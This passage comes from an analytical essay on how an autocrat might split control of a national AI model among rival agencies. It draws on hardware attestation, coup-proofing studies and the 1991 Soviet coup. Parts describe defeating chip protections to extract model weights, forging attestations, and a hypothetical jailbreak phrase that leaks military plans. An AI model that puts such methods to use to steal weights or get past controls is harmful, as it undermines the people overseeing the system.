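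Intel and AMD replied that their products were not designed to stop attacks of this kind. Nvidia said that physical security, in addition to the processor's protection, reduced the risk. That is a reasonable answer for an ordinary cloud customer, because a large cloud company guards its buildings, has a reputation to lose and mainly needs to stop its own rogue employees. But an autocrat's infrastructure agency controls the computers, so the protection is supposed to restrain the same organization that guards the servers. That agency could also practice the attacks for months on spare machines.

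According to *CloakLM* (2026), the weights sit in the AI chip's memory in readable form because constant decryption would slow the model too much, and the chip controls which programs may read them. Asad and Grunseid instead describe the weights as encrypted the whole time, including in that memory. The memory is in the same package as the processor, which makes it harder to reach than ordinary server memory, but a state agency might still be able to reach it.

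Suppose the infrastructure agency has a 10% chance of joining a plot and, if it joins, a 30% chance of defeating the protection alone. If it fails, suppose there is a 10% chance that the security service helps it. The plotters then get the model with probability 0.1 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1), or 3.7%. With perfect protection the figure was 1%. If the agency could always defeat the protection, the figure would be 10%, the same as if it controlled everything. The 30% is invented, but the calculation shows how quickly weak protection cancels the benefit of dividing the roles.

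Nuclear weapons also have locks that must resist the people holding them. From the 1960s the United States fitted warheads with permissive action links, switches that stop a weapon from working without the right code. Some designs disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. As Narang points out, such locks only delay a thief, but the delay is valuable with a warhead. Breaking into one would probably put it out of service and attract attention, and guards could retake it. An infrastructure agency, by contrast, could attack one server while thousands of others ran normally.

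Disabling a stolen warhead works because the thief has only one. If an attack destroys a server, the agency loses one machine out of thousands and still has the locked file. A failed lock also exposes only one warhead, while one failed server exposes the model the whole state uses.

Better physical security could make an attack much harder. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes recent work that ties an attestation to evidence that the server is a particular registered machine in a secured data center. The security service could then reject attestations from spare machines and from stolen keys that didn't match its list. In Mithril Security's scheme the custodian supplies the server, so the security service could also build and seal the machines itself, inspect them without warning, and require two people from different agencies to be present whenever one is opened.

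The guards would then matter as much as the cryptography. The security service holds the decryption keys, so if it also supplied the guards, as suggested earlier, a plot that included it would have both the keys and armed men inside the data center. The ruler would be safer with guards from another organization, such as his own bodyguard, and inspectors from the security service who could look at the machines but not take them over.

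Zhou and colleagues reviewed 50 defenses for AI services and found that a customer can't adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider without the provider's cooperation. The infrastructure agency would therefore have to help install and maintain the equipment meant to restrain it, and could blame delays or missing inspection records on technical faults.

### Whose signature is on the report

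A custodian that accepts an attestation is trusting the company that made the chip. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes how an Intel processor's signature traces back to a key that Intel has certified, and how an Nvidia chip signs with a key that traces back to an identity built into the device. The custodian can't check that identity by looking at the chip, so it relies on the manufacturer to have given keys only to real chips and to have kept no copies.

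Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies. An autocracy that used their chips would add an outside party to the division of control, one whose chief the ruler could not appoint or dismiss. A manufacturer that secretly issued a false identity, perhaps on its government's orders, could make a compromised machine look genuine. It could also declare real chips untrustworthy, forcing the security service to either stop the model or ignore warnings that might be true. The manufacturer would still need access to a data center or an ally inside the state to get the weights, so the danger is greatest if a foreign intelligence service is working with one of the ruler's own agencies.

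An open standard for AI attestation lets a government check a report with its own software instead of the manufacturer's, but the manufacturer still supplies the key that signs the report. The Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates launched one such standard with the American company OPAQUE. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OPAQUE and TII Launch Open Standard for Verifiable AI Governance* quotes a definition of AI sovereignty as "the ability to verify, not trust".

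A state with the industry to make its own chips could avoid foreign signatures, but the chipmaker would then become another participant whose loyalty mattered. If it belonged to the infrastructure agency, that agency could sign reports about its own machines. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from iPhones, has a similar structure, since Apple designs the chips and operates the servers. *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Stanger, 2026) cites it as a consumer-scale demonstration that operators can prove what their machines run without reading what users do. However, the system protects users' data from Apple and doesn't need to hide the models from Apple, which owns them.

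An autocrat would want the signing authority to be as independent as possible of the agency that runs the servers. He could require two signatures on each report, one from the chip and one from a small separate device that the security service made and installed in each server. Anyone forging a report would then have to defeat both. Nobody seems to have tested this between hostile agencies of one government.

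Domestic chips might also be less secure. University researchers were able to expose the flaws of 2025 because they could buy the processors, take them apart and publish what they found. An autocracy that treated its chips as a state secret would have fewer outsiders looking for mistakes, and an engineer who found one might be afraid to report it. The infrastructure agency, which would handle the chips every day, might be the first to discover a weakness and would have good reason to hide it.

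## Do rival agencies prevent coups or join them?

Even unbreakable technical controls on an AI system won't protect a ruler if the agencies that share control of it join the same plot. Many rulers have set armed organizations against one another, and political scientists have compared the results. Overall, rival forces seem to make coups more likely to fail but don't seem to discourage officers from attempting them.

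### Fewer successes, but not fewer attempts

The political scientist Erica De Bruin built one of the most detailed data sets on counterbalancing. She used more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources to list the security forces of 110 countries over fifty years, including presidential guards, secret police, militarized police and militias (De Bruin 2021, *6+1 Questions*). She recorded who supervised each force and how it was staffed, equipped and deployed, to judge whether it could stand up to the army.

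De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced the military with other security forces. However, these rulers did not face fewer attempts, and creating a new security force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year.

She also studied 16 coup attempts closely, 12 that failed and four that succeeded, to see why counterbalancing helps. It might make plots hard to organize, because the leaders of separate forces rarely meet and would attract suspicion if they did. Or the rival force might fight back because it expects the plotters to disband it once they are in power. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of her 2020 book, reports that the cases mostly supported the second explanation. This is a problem for dividing control of AI, which relies mainly on making plots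 hard to organize, because a custodian who holds a key can refuse to use it but can't fight the plotters.

A new presidential guard can make coups less likely to succeed but more likely to happen. *When to Expect a Coup D'État?* (Gassebner, Gutmann and Voigt, 2016) helps to explain why. In its account, a plotter compares his present position with p × B + (1 − p) × C, where p is the chance of success, B is what he gets if he wins and C is what he gets if he fails. Suppose B is 10, C is −10 and p is 50%. A coup is then worth 0 to him, so a general whose present position is worth 1 stays loyal. A new guard that lowers p to 40% makes the coup worth −2. But if the guard also takes so much of his budget and standing that his position is now worth −3, he will attempt the coup anyway. If he expects the guard to get stronger, he also has a reason to act soon.

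Whether a ruler gains from creating a rival force depends on how much it lowers the success rate of coups and how much it raises the chance of an attempt. According to The Strategy Bridge, nearly half of coup attempts succeed. Suppose a ruler faces a 4% chance of an attempt each year and half of attempts succeed, so his yearly risk of losing power is 2%. If a new force cuts the success rate to 35%, his yearly risk falls to 1.4%. If creating the force also doubles the chance of an attempt in the first year, his risk that year is 2.8%, and his cumulative risk does not fall below what it would have been without the force until the third year. The 4%, the 35% and the doubling are invented for illustration.

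De Bruin found that new intelligence services and popular militias raised the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, while new presidential guards and militarized police had no statistically significant effect. A ruler who set up a new secret service to hold the model weights would therefore be creating one of the riskier kinds of force. Giving the weights to an agency that the army is already used to would probably be safer.

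De Bruin acknowledges that new forces may not cause the coup attempts that follow them. A ruler who senses a plot may create a new guard in response, and the plotters may then go ahead as planned. She also found that an armed counterweight makes a coup attempt more likely to turn into a civil war. She contrasts the bloodless Dominican coup of 1963 with the 1965 coup, which led to war.

### Conflicting studies

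Other researchers disagree with De Bruin and with one another about which part of a coup counterbalancing affects. *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes* (Böhmelt and Pilster, 2015) uses data for 1975–1999. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (Powell, 2012) tests several measures, and *Coup-proofing* (Jin, 2024) summarizes the results.

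| Study and measure | Fewer attempts? | Fewer successes? |
|---|---|---|
| De Bruin: forces able to counter the army | No, and more just after a new force appears | Yes |
| Böhmelt and Pilster: balance between military organizations | Yes, up to about two equal forces, after which the risk may rise again | No robust support |
| Powell: number of effective ground combat organizations | No | No |
| Powell: presence of paramilitary forces | Yes | Yes |

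Some of the disagreement comes from measurement. A count of ground forces leaves out a secret police service with no tanks, and a yes-or-no variable for paramilitaries counts a village militia the same as an armored guard division. Jin thinks each indicator captures only part of what rulers do, so he combines several, including purges, military spending and civilian control of ministries, into a single estimate for 76 countries between 1965 and 2005.

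Gassebner and his colleagues tested whether 66 proposed causes of coups held up when the statistical model changed. They ran more than three million regressions on monthly data for 164 countries from 1952 to 2011, and most of the causes did not hold up. Slow economic growth, earlier coups and other political violence were especially likely to lead to an attempt. They did not examine whether the attempts succeeded. In a review of De Bruin's book, Gutmann wrote that his own research had left him "unimpressed" by counterbalancing as a way to prevent coups, a view he considered consistent with her findings.

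The view that rival agencies prevent coups owes much to James Quinlivan's 1999 article on coup-proofing in the Middle East. According to Jin, Quinlivan argued that several internal security agencies with overlapping duties, each with its own channel to the leader, could watch the army continuously and stop plotters from recruiting sympathizers. Rulers also filled sensitive posts with people from what he called communities of trust, groups that the existing regime favors.

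*The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the same region from 1950 to 2013, is less encouraging. Sophisticated coup-proofing ended the waves of repeated coups and gave rulers more time in power, but their risk of a coup remained high even after many years in office. De Bruin also criticizes many earlier studies for concentrating on rulers who counterbalanced and stayed in power, which makes it hard to know whether counterbalancing kept them there.

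An autocrat could reasonably conclude that rivalry between agencies improves his chance of surviving a coup attempt, but the evidence that it would prevent an attempt is much weaker.

### The guardianship dilemma

An autocrat needs a guard, but a guard strong enough to protect him is also strong enough to replace him. Scholars call this the guardianship dilemma. It would apply to whichever agency had the best AI.

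McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, argue that the usual version of the dilemma is too simple. A general who overthrows the ruler still has to defeat the state's other enemies, so a serious outside threat can keep him loyal. In their model, the ruler chooses a general and gives him resources, the general stays loyal or attempts a coup, and whoever is then in charge faces the outside threat.

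Let P be the chance that the coup succeeds, Q the chance of defeating the outside threat, b what the general receives under the present ruler, and c what he loses by attempting a coup. Ruling the state himself is worth 1. He can expect b × Q if he stays loyal and P × Q − c if he rebels, so a coup is worthwhile when Q × (P − b) is greater than c.

Suppose the general has four units of strength, the ruler's own defenses have one and the outside threat has 20. The model sets each side's chance of winning equal to its share of the two sides' combined strength, so P is 4/5, or 0.8, and Q is 4/24, or about 0.17. If b is 0.3 and c is 0.1, the gain is 0.17 × (0.8 − 0.3), or about 0.08, which is less than c, so he stays loyal. If the outside threat has only one unit of strength, Q rises to 0.8, the gain rises to 0.4 and he rebels.

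McMahon and Slantchev conclude that the danger comes from uncertainty about the threat. A ruler who knew the threat was small would give the general fewer resources. But if the general knows the enemy is weak and the ruler believes it is strong, the ruler equips an army that has no reason to stay loyal. If the ruler underestimates the enemy, he gets a loyal army that loses the war. An AI model that gave the ruler an independent assessment of the intelligence could narrow the gap between what he and the general know, provided that the model had no hidden loyalty and the army didn't choose its inputs.

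Their model can also show what AI might change, although they don't apply it to AI. Suppose a new system doubles the general's effectiveness to eight units while the outside threat stays at 20. His chance of beating the ruler (P) rises to 0.89 and his chance of beating the foreign enemy (Q) rises to 0.29. The gain from a coup rises to 0.17, so he now rebels despite the serious threat.

If control is divided so that he has the AI when he fights for the ruler but loses it during a coup, loyalty is worth 0.3 × 0.29, or 0.09. If the other agencies would keep refusing him the AI after he won, a coup would be worth 0.8 × 0.17 − 0.1, or 0.03, and he would stay loyal. If they would start working for him after he won, a coup would be worth 0.8 × 0.29 − 0.1, or 0.13, and he would rebel.

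In this example, the deterrent depends entirely on how the coup leader expects the other agencies to behave after he wins. A security service that feared a purge might destroy its keys or keep fighting. The infrastructure agency would have less reason to resist, because every government needs someone to run its data centers.

### The Soviet coup of August 1991

The Soviet Union had elaborate controls on nuclear launches and a secret police that watched the army. In August 1991 the heads of both the KGB and the Defense Ministry turned against the president, Mikhail Gorbachev. *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin 2004) translates officers' testimony from a book by the prosecutors, Valentin Stepankov and Yevgeny Lisov.

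Gorbachev was on vacation at Foros, in Crimea. Nine General Staff officers had come with him to operate his nuclear briefcase, a communications terminal for authorizing the use of nuclear weapons. Three at a time were on duty in a guesthouse about a hundred meters from his residence. The officers took orders only from the president, but KGB guards controlled who entered and left the grounds. The off-duty officers stayed in a nearby town, where they had no radio or television and no telephone of their own.

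At 16:32 on August 18, the duty officers' equipment signaled that every line had failed, and their television went blank. They could still reach the nearby government exchange by radio telephone, but were told only that there had been "a breakdown". Soon afterward a KGB general took the senior duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Kirillov, to see General Varennikov, the commander of the ground forces and one of the plotters. Varennikov told him that this was how things should be, that it would last 24 hours and that the president knew. Kirillov questioned the KGB general in charge of guarding the leadership, who told him it was none of his business. Kirillov also tried the direct line to Gorbachev, but it was dead.

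In Moscow, Colonel Boldyrev, whose General Staff division ran the nuclear briefcase, learned of the communications fault after 17:00. The next morning a duty officer told him that a rock slide had damaged the cable. Boldyrev doubted this because he had already heard on the radio that an Emergency Committee had taken power.

Boldyrev's superior, General Denisov, ordered him to bring the terminal and its crew back to Moscow, but Boldyrev couldn't reach them. After a deputy to KGB chairman Vladimir Kryuchkov gave permission, Denisov gave Boldyrev a number that would work. Meanwhile, KGB border guards had turned away the relief shift, though one of their officers lent the men a transistor radio so they could hear the news. The duty crew left the residence by 14:00 and flew to Moscow that evening on the president's plane. They had erased the terminal's memory, which made it useless.

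This account is fairly solid, because officers in two places described the same failure at the same time and had little reason to invent their own meekness. Tsypkin attributes the failure to decades of fear of the secret police. The KGB and the military were supposed to watch each other, but the KGB chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov, and the defense minister, Dmitry Yazov, both took part in the 1991 coup.

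### What people later claimed about the missiles

It is much less certain who could have launched the missiles. During the coup, the space scientist Roald Sagdeyev thought the plotters had probably obtained Gorbachev's codes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Several Experts Say Coup Raised Scary Questions on Nuclear Controls* (1991). He believed that the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, could launch by combining them with Yazov's. Sagdeyev was in Washington and had no inside information. The newspaper also corrected its statement that Moiseyev supported the plotters, which nobody had established. Tsypkin still counts Moiseyev as a supporter.

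According to The Moscow Times, Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper that he had changed the codes and made all three briefcases useless. This account made him the hero when people suspected him of disloyalty. Tsypkin reports a different version from Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet missile officer, in which operators in Moscow switched off Yazov's and Moiseyev's briefcases after Gorbachev's briefcase disappeared. The two versions may describe the same event, but they credit different people.

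The best-known claim comes from Bruce Blair, who was studying Soviet command arrangements with the Soviet expert Gennady Pavlov. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet ICBMs Called Secure During Coup* reports that Blair told American senators the commanders of the navy, air force and strategic rocket forces had agreed to disobey any launch order from the plotters. He found it "unsettling" that so much had depended on them. Tsypkin also reports such an agreement and cites the memoirs of the air force commander, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, as evidence that the commanders had doubts about the coup.

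The claim is plausible but untested, since there is no evidence that the plotters ever tried to launch anything. Sokolski and Tertrais (2013), in *Nuclear Weapons Security Crises*, warn that people involved in such episodes may later have reasons to embellish or lie. By the time anyone asked, the coup had failed, and every senior officer had reason to say he had opposed it. The commanders also doubted that the coup would succeed, so even if they did make the agreement, they may have been siding with whoever they expected to win.

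Officials also disagreed about how the system worked. Boldyrev testified that disconnecting the president's terminal disabled the whole command system. Yuri Maslyukov, who headed the commission overseeing the defense industry, said the General Staff could launch a retaliatory strike without the president. Pavlov's testimony may reconcile the two accounts. He said all three briefcase holders had to authorize a first use, but a response to a nuclear attack would be more automatic.

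The coup attempt failed, as De Bruin's results would lead one to expect where forces are divided. But this is only one case, and much of the resistance came from Boris Yeltsin's government and parliament in the Russian republic, which were not rival security agencies. The vice president, Gennady Yanaev, also hurt the plotters' cause by appearing on television with shaking hands. Tsypkin thinks the military was not eager to give a nuclear briefcase to a man who might be out of office within days, and he finds no evidence that Yanaev received one.

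### Seizing the model or denying it to the ruler

The 1991 Soviet coup plotters took control of nuclear weapons away from Gorbachev in a few minutes, though they didn't gain it themselves. Plotters might likewise cut an autocrat off from an AI model without gaining control of it, because any one of the three agencies can stop the model.

In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine argues that soldiers can betray a dictator by staging a coup or by refusing to defend him against an uprising. He thinks dictators fear competent armies mainly because such armies often survive a change of regime and so have less reason to save the ruler. An infrastructure agency is in much the same position, since it can expect to keep its job under the next government.

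Dividing control makes it easier for plotters to deny the ruler his AI, even though it lowers the chance that they can seize it to between 0.1% and 3.6% in the earlier example. If one agency controls everything and has the same 10% chance of joining a plot as in that example, plotters can deny him the AI 10% of the time. With three agencies, any one of which can withhold it, the chance is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. With the shared crisis from that example, it is about 22%.

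The two-of-three key split removes most of this problem. If the infrastructure agency runs the machines and holds one share, plotters can stop the model only by recruiting that agency or both of the others. The chance of that is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01, or about 11%, and the shared crisis hardly changes it. The army could still disconnect its own weapons and databases.

If AI runs the ruler's surveillance system or his robot guards, losing it during a coup could decide the outcome. As a backup, he might keep a weaker open-weight model that can run without a key from anyone on machines his bodyguard controls. The bodyguard would then be more powerful, and the ruler would have to trust it more.

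Plotters can also deny the ruler the model by capturing him. Matthews (2025), in *If You'll Be My Bodyguard*, studied coups from 1950 to 2017 and found that capturing the leader made success more likely. Capture seemed less likely if the regime already had a presidential guard. In the reference case the ruler holds no key, so he can use the model only through the chiefs. If plotters isolate him, he can't reach the chiefs, and they can't tell whether orders in his name are genuine. Varennikov's assurance that the president knew about it would have sounded the same whether or not it was true.

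The ruler could make the model's keys renew only if he sent a signal every few hours. If plotters held him, the model would stop for everyone, including loyal officers trying to rescue him. If the keys renewed without his signal, the plotters could keep using the model. Giving a deputy the same power would help only if the deputy was loyal. In the 1991 Soviet coup attempt, Gorbachev's legal successor, Vice President Yanaev, was the plotters' figurehead.

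### Each agency as the plotter

The agencies in the reference case differ in what they could do alone and in what they would need from others.

| Plotter | What it can do alone | What it can deny the ruler | Whom it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security service | Spy on rivals, arrest them and mislead the ruler about who is loyal | The model, by withholding keys | The infrastructure agency to run the model, and troops to hold the capital |
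| Infrastructure agency | Run an open-weight model on the state's machines | Everything in the data centers, at once | The security service for the keys, unless it breaks the locks, and an armed force |
| Army | Carry out a conventional coup and occupy the data centers | Its own weapons and databases, and any site it surrounds | Nobody to take the palace, but both other agencies to run the model |
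| Licensed firm | Misuse the jobs that the model already does for it | Its own services | An agency with armed men |

A coup plot is most dangerous to an autocrat when it includes the security service, which would normally report it. In 1991 the KGB also guarded the president and ran the telephones, so a General Staff officer needed its permission to call his own men. Russian presidents seem to have learned from this. Tsypkin writes that Yeltsin split the KGB into several agencies. Vladimir Putin later returned some of them to its main successor, but as of 2004 he had kept his bodyguards, his communications and the wartime bunkers outside it. An autocrat who gave the security service the weights should likewise keep his telephones and bodyguards out of its control.

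The infrastructure agency has no soldiers, so it is weak on its own and would do little as a counterweight in De Bruin's sense. Its engineers might also obey an officer who arrived with troops and claimed to have the ruler's approval. But it would be a valuable ally in a coup, because it could shut down the ruler's AI while keeping some machines running for the plotters.

The army needs the other agencies least. It could take the palace without AI and then order the other chiefs to cooperate, so what they do after its victory matters a great deal. The security service could destroy the keys, much as the briefcase crew erased its terminal, and deprive the army of the model at least until it found a readable copy or a builder who had kept one. But someone would have to decide within hours that the ruler had really fallen, and a false alarm would destroy the ruler's own access. A sealed backup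 key would prevent that, but the army could search for it.

These descriptions treat each agency as a single actor, which may be wrong. Sokolski and Tertrais report that China's nuclear research center split between two factions in September 1966, during the Cultural Revolution. During the 1961 coup in Algiers, officers with competing loyalties contested control of a French nuclear test site and the device kept there. A ruler might likewise find that his security chief is loyal but the night shift holding the keys is not. He could require staff from different units to release each key, though this would add further delay.

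### Evidence that would settle the question

Researchers have studied rulers who divided armed forces among rivals, but not rulers who divided control of a tool such as AI. If counterbalancing works because rival forces fight back, agencies that can only refuse to cooperate may offer much less protection. But more people might be willing to refuse than to fight, because a custodian who misses a message or reports a technical fault risks less than a guard who opens fire.

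An army that loses its own working model to a divided system would probably be more resentful than one that never had a model. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) builds on research suggesting that coup-proofing depends heavily on timing. A ruler might therefore face less opposition if he divided control before any agency came to rely on the system.

The most useful evidence would come from supplies and equipment that past rulers kept from the people who used them, such as ammunition, fuel, military communications and nuclear components. Researchers could record whether the army controlled each of these or depended on another organization for it, by country and year, and compare how often coups began and how often they succeeded. They would also need trial records and memoirs, like those from 1991, to learn whether the custodian refused the plotters, joined them or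 followed orders.

Simply comparing rulers who lock up the ammunition with those who don't would have the same flaw as the evidence on new security forces, because rulers who expect a coup may be the most likely to lock it up. The most informative cases would be those in which a ruler divided control of a tool for reasons unrelated to coups. The early Soviet bomb might qualify, since industry kept it mainly because it was difficult to assemble. The best evidence that division works would be plots that officers abandoned because they couldn't get the tool, but these would be hard to find.

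There may also have been too few coups to settle the question statistically. If dividing a tool cut the success rate of coups from 50% to 35%, researchers would need about 170 attempts with a divided tool and 170 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. McMahon and Slantchev cite a count of 260 coups that removed leaders worldwide between 1919 and 2004. If roughly half of attempts succeed, there were roughly 500 attempts in that period, and probably only a small share of them took place where a separate organization held something the plotters needed.

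De Bruin also limits her findings to traditional military coups and excludes leaders who seize extra powers for themselves. A few engineers using AI to take over a government would differ from both, so exercises might be more informative than history. A government could have armed men deliver a realistic but false order to data center staff, claiming the ruler's approval, and see whether the staff started the model, shut it down or called someone to check. An autocrat could run such an exercise in secret, but one of the agencies would have to organize it.

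## What division would cost in performance and cooperation

Dividing control of AI among rival agencies would hamper an autocrat's operations every day, whether or not anyone plotted against him. Agencies that have to check one another take longer to put a model to work, and each knows less about how the model behaves, which would reduce performance even if they were on good terms. Agencies that compete for the ruler's favor may also obstruct one another on purpose. The evidence on both problems comes mostly from armies, secret police and intelligence services.

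### Armies that their rulers hold back

Some dictatorships fight much better than others with similar resources. In *The Dictator's Army*, Talmadge attributes this difference to what their rulers fear. A ruler who faces a serious threat of a coup tends to run his army in ways that make it fight worse, while one who feels safe at home and has ambitions abroad tends to run it well.

In her 2011 dissertation, *Explaining Military Effectiveness*, which preceded her book, Talmadge looks at promotions, training, command and the flow of information. Under what she calls worst practices, the ruler promotes officers for loyalty and passes over good fighters. He restricts training, keeps decisions to himself, narrows every commander's authority and discourages units from sharing information. Under best practices, he does the reverse without giving up political control.

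She tested this on pairs of countries that looked evenly matched. North and South Vietnam had similar incomes, populations and colonial histories, and the South also received massive American aid. Its leaders still imposed worst practices on most of the army, which fought poorly. They treated the 1st Division better, and it performed about as well as the North's units in the war's major battles.

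Iran and Iraq both used worst practices for most of their war and were deadlocked from about 1982 to 1986. In 1986 Saddam Hussein adopted something close to best practices for the Republican Guard while running the rest of his army as before. The Guard improved quickly and won the series of short battles that ended the war in 1988. *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance* (Talmadge 2013) attributes the change to a shift in how Saddam saw the threats around him. His policies changed again after the war, and by 1991 the army was ineffective once more.

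The comparisons within one army are the most persuasive evidence, because the Guard and the ordinary divisions had the same ruler, culture and enemy. But four countries are a small sample. Saddam may also have given the Guard better men and weapons, in which case the new practices explain only part of its better performance.

*Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (Pilster and Böhmelt, 2011) looked for the same pattern across many battles by measuring how many attackers died for each defender killed. According to a review of the research, *Coup-proofing and civil war* (Sudduth, 2016), this ratio rose as the attacker's coup-proofing increased relative to the defender's. An army that lost 1,000 soldiers while killing 500 would have a ratio of 2, and a more heavily coup-proofed army attacking the same enemy would tend to have a higher one. The measure is relative,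 so two heavily coup-proofed armies may cancel out each other's handicap, as Iran's and Iraq's seem to have done for years.

Sudduth explains that coup-proofing damages military performance because commanders whom the ruler frequently reassigns don't get to know their troops, and units barred from training together can't coordinate in battle. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, adds that rival forces take resources away from the regular army.

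Bharadvaj and Woods (2022), in *When Strongmen Invade, They Bring Their Pathologies With Them*, describe failings in Iraq's 1980 invasion of Iran. Some of the Iraqi air force thought it was preparing for an exercise until hours before the attack, so aircraft carried the wrong munitions and fuel. Saddam himself decided the size of individual trenches. Bharadvaj and Woods see the same failings in Russia's invasion of Ukraine, though they wrote less than three months into that war. They call regime type only one of many influences.

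Close control does not always weaken an army. Talmadge points out that Hitler and Israel's David Ben-Gurion both exerted intense personal control over their officers, and both armies fought very well. The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in 2020 that some regimes have kept control of their armies without weakening them. McMahon's *Protecting the State* (2015) suggests that a ruler can do this by filling a force with men tied to his regime, because he then has less need to limit what it can do. McMahon's main case is also Iraq during its war with Iran, so he and Talmadge explain the same improvement differently. Both may be right, since Saddam could have had a new reason to strengthen the Guard and also trusted it enough to do so.

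### Loyal subordinates and able ones

Choosing people for their loyalty has its own drawback. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin built a model of this drawback in "Dictators and Their Viziers" (a vizier is a ruler's chief minister). In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin calls it a "toy model" that illustrates a mechanism but can't give precise forecasts.

An able minister is dangerous to an autocrat because he can tell a strong conspiracy from a weak one. As an invented example, suppose that staying loyal is worth 3 to a minister, joining a successful coup is worth 10, and joining a failed one is worth 0 because he is executed. With his help, strong plotters win 80% of the time and weak ones 10%, and one plot in four is strong. An able minister joins strong plotters, because 0.8 × 10 = 8 is more than 3, and refuses weak ones, because 0.1 × 10 = 1 is less. A mediocre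 minister can't tell them apart, so he judges every plot by the average chance of success, 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 10% = 27.5%. Joining is then worth 2.75 to him, and he stays loyal.

The ruler gets that loyalty from a minister who also misjudges everything else. And if one plot in three were strong, joining would be worth 3.3 even to the mediocre minister, so he would betray the ruler too.

Other models reach a similar result by different routes. In Zakharov's model, from *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (2016), able people have less reason to protect the present ruler because they have good prospects under the next one. In *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, Egorov and Sonin (2026) add a vicious circle. Repression makes losing power more dangerous for a ruler, so he values loyalty even more, gets worse advice and makes worse decisions. They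 count Saddam's attack on Kuwait among the disasters their theory should explain.

Dividing control of AI might let a ruler hire the best engineers for his data centers, because their talent would be less dangerous to him if they held no keys and commanded no troops. The viziers model doesn't mention AI, but it suggests a new problem. A mediocre minister is safe for the ruler only while he can't judge a conspiracy's chances, and a good AI adviser could judge them for him.

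### What the military evidence implies for AI

Division of control would reproduce some of Talmadge's worst practices but not all of them.

| Worst practice in an army | Equivalent with divided AI | Does division require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting for loyalty | Choosing loyal engineers over able ones | No. It may let the ruler hire abler ones. |
| Restricting training | Few joint rehearsals with the model | No, but rehearsals let the agencies' staffs get to know one another and perhaps conspire. |
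| Concentrating and splitting command | No officer can start the model by himself | Yes |
| Blocking information | Each agency keeps its records to itself | Partly. The agencies have to share requests and software, but not data. |

Dividing control would probably hurt performance less in ordinary jobs than the military findings suggest. Tanks, infantry and artillery have to react to one another within minutes under fire. A planning staff using a model that is already running needs the other agencies only to keep the power on and the keys valid. Fear of the secret police does not make the model timid, though it might make the officer who reads its advice timid.

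Division is likely to cause more trouble whenever something changes or breaks. If the model starts giving bad supply plans, the fault could lie in the army's instructions, the infrastructure agency's software or the weights themselves. Engineers usually find such faults by changing one part at a time and watching the others, but each agency can examine only its own part.

### One update from the laboratory to the army

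Suppose the state laboratory that trains the national model finishes a new version. It gives the weights, training data and code to testers from another agency, who look for mistakes and hidden loyalties. The infrastructure agency decides when the testers get the chips they need. The security service, the infrastructure agency and the army then compare fingerprints of the weights file, and each approves it.

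The security service encrypts the weights, and the infrastructure agency copies them to its data centers. After the other agencies have read the source code for a new version of the program that runs the model, the infrastructure agency installs that version. The security service then adds the program's fingerprint to its approved list and starts releasing keys. Finally, the army connects the new model to its databases and checks that it still handles the usual jobs.

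The times below are invented. They compare one agency doing everything with the divided arrangement.

| Step | Who can delay it, and how | Days, one agency | Days, divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand over weights and training records | Laboratory, by calling some records secret | 1 | 5 |
| Test the model | Infrastructure agency, by giving the testers too few chips. Testers, by asking for more time. | 10 | 20 |
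| Approve the fingerprint | Any of the three agencies, by not signing | 1 | 7 |
| Encrypt and copy the weights | Security service or infrastructure agency | 1 | 3 |
| Review and install the program | Any of the three agencies, by questioning the code | 2 | 7 |
| Release the keys | Security service | 0 | 3 |
| Connect and try out the model | Army, by refusing to switch | 5 | 15 |
| Total | | 20 | 60 |

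In this example the new model enters service 40 days later under divided control. If the laboratory finishes a version every 180 days, the model in use is on average 110 days old with one agency and 150 days old with three. That loss is fairly small, and users might not notice it in supply plans or translations.

The delay matters more if the ruler wants to stay ahead of models that anyone can download. If his lead over them is about half a year, 60 days of approvals use up a third of it, compared with a ninth under one agency. If the army also sends one version in four back for retesting, the average delay rises to about 78 days, compared with 26 under one agency, not counting the time the laboratory needs for repairs.

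Urgent repairs would suffer most. Suppose someone discovers a phrase that makes the model reveal military plans. A single agency could skip most of the steps and install a fix within days. To match that speed, rival agencies would need an emergency procedure with fewer checks, which would give a plotter at the laboratory a reason to call his own update urgent. A safer rule would let any two agencies restore the previous version in an emergency, since all three have already approved it. The ruler would have a less capable model for a while, but nobody could use the emergency to install an unchecked one.

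### Data that stays with its owner

A model also needs the right records. To plan supplies for a border force, it might need the army's stock lists, the railway's timetables and police reports of unrest along the route. If three agencies hold these records and won't share them, a better model will improve the plan only slightly.

Chinese specialists have complained about this kind of problem in print. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), a report by Sam Bresnick for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on AI and warfare in which Chinese defense experts described difficulties collecting and managing military data, among other technical problems. Chinese military writers also commonly use the phrase "information islands" for systems that can't exchange data. These experts may stress problems that their own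 institutes would receive money to solve, but they have little to gain from embarrassing the army in public.

Democracies have the same trouble. In 2019 the RAND Corporation, an American research organization, found that the Pentagon's new joint AI center lacked the authority and visibility across the department that it needed. In 2021 the Pentagon's leaders ordered its parts to share their data as widely as possible, which suggests they weren't already doing so.

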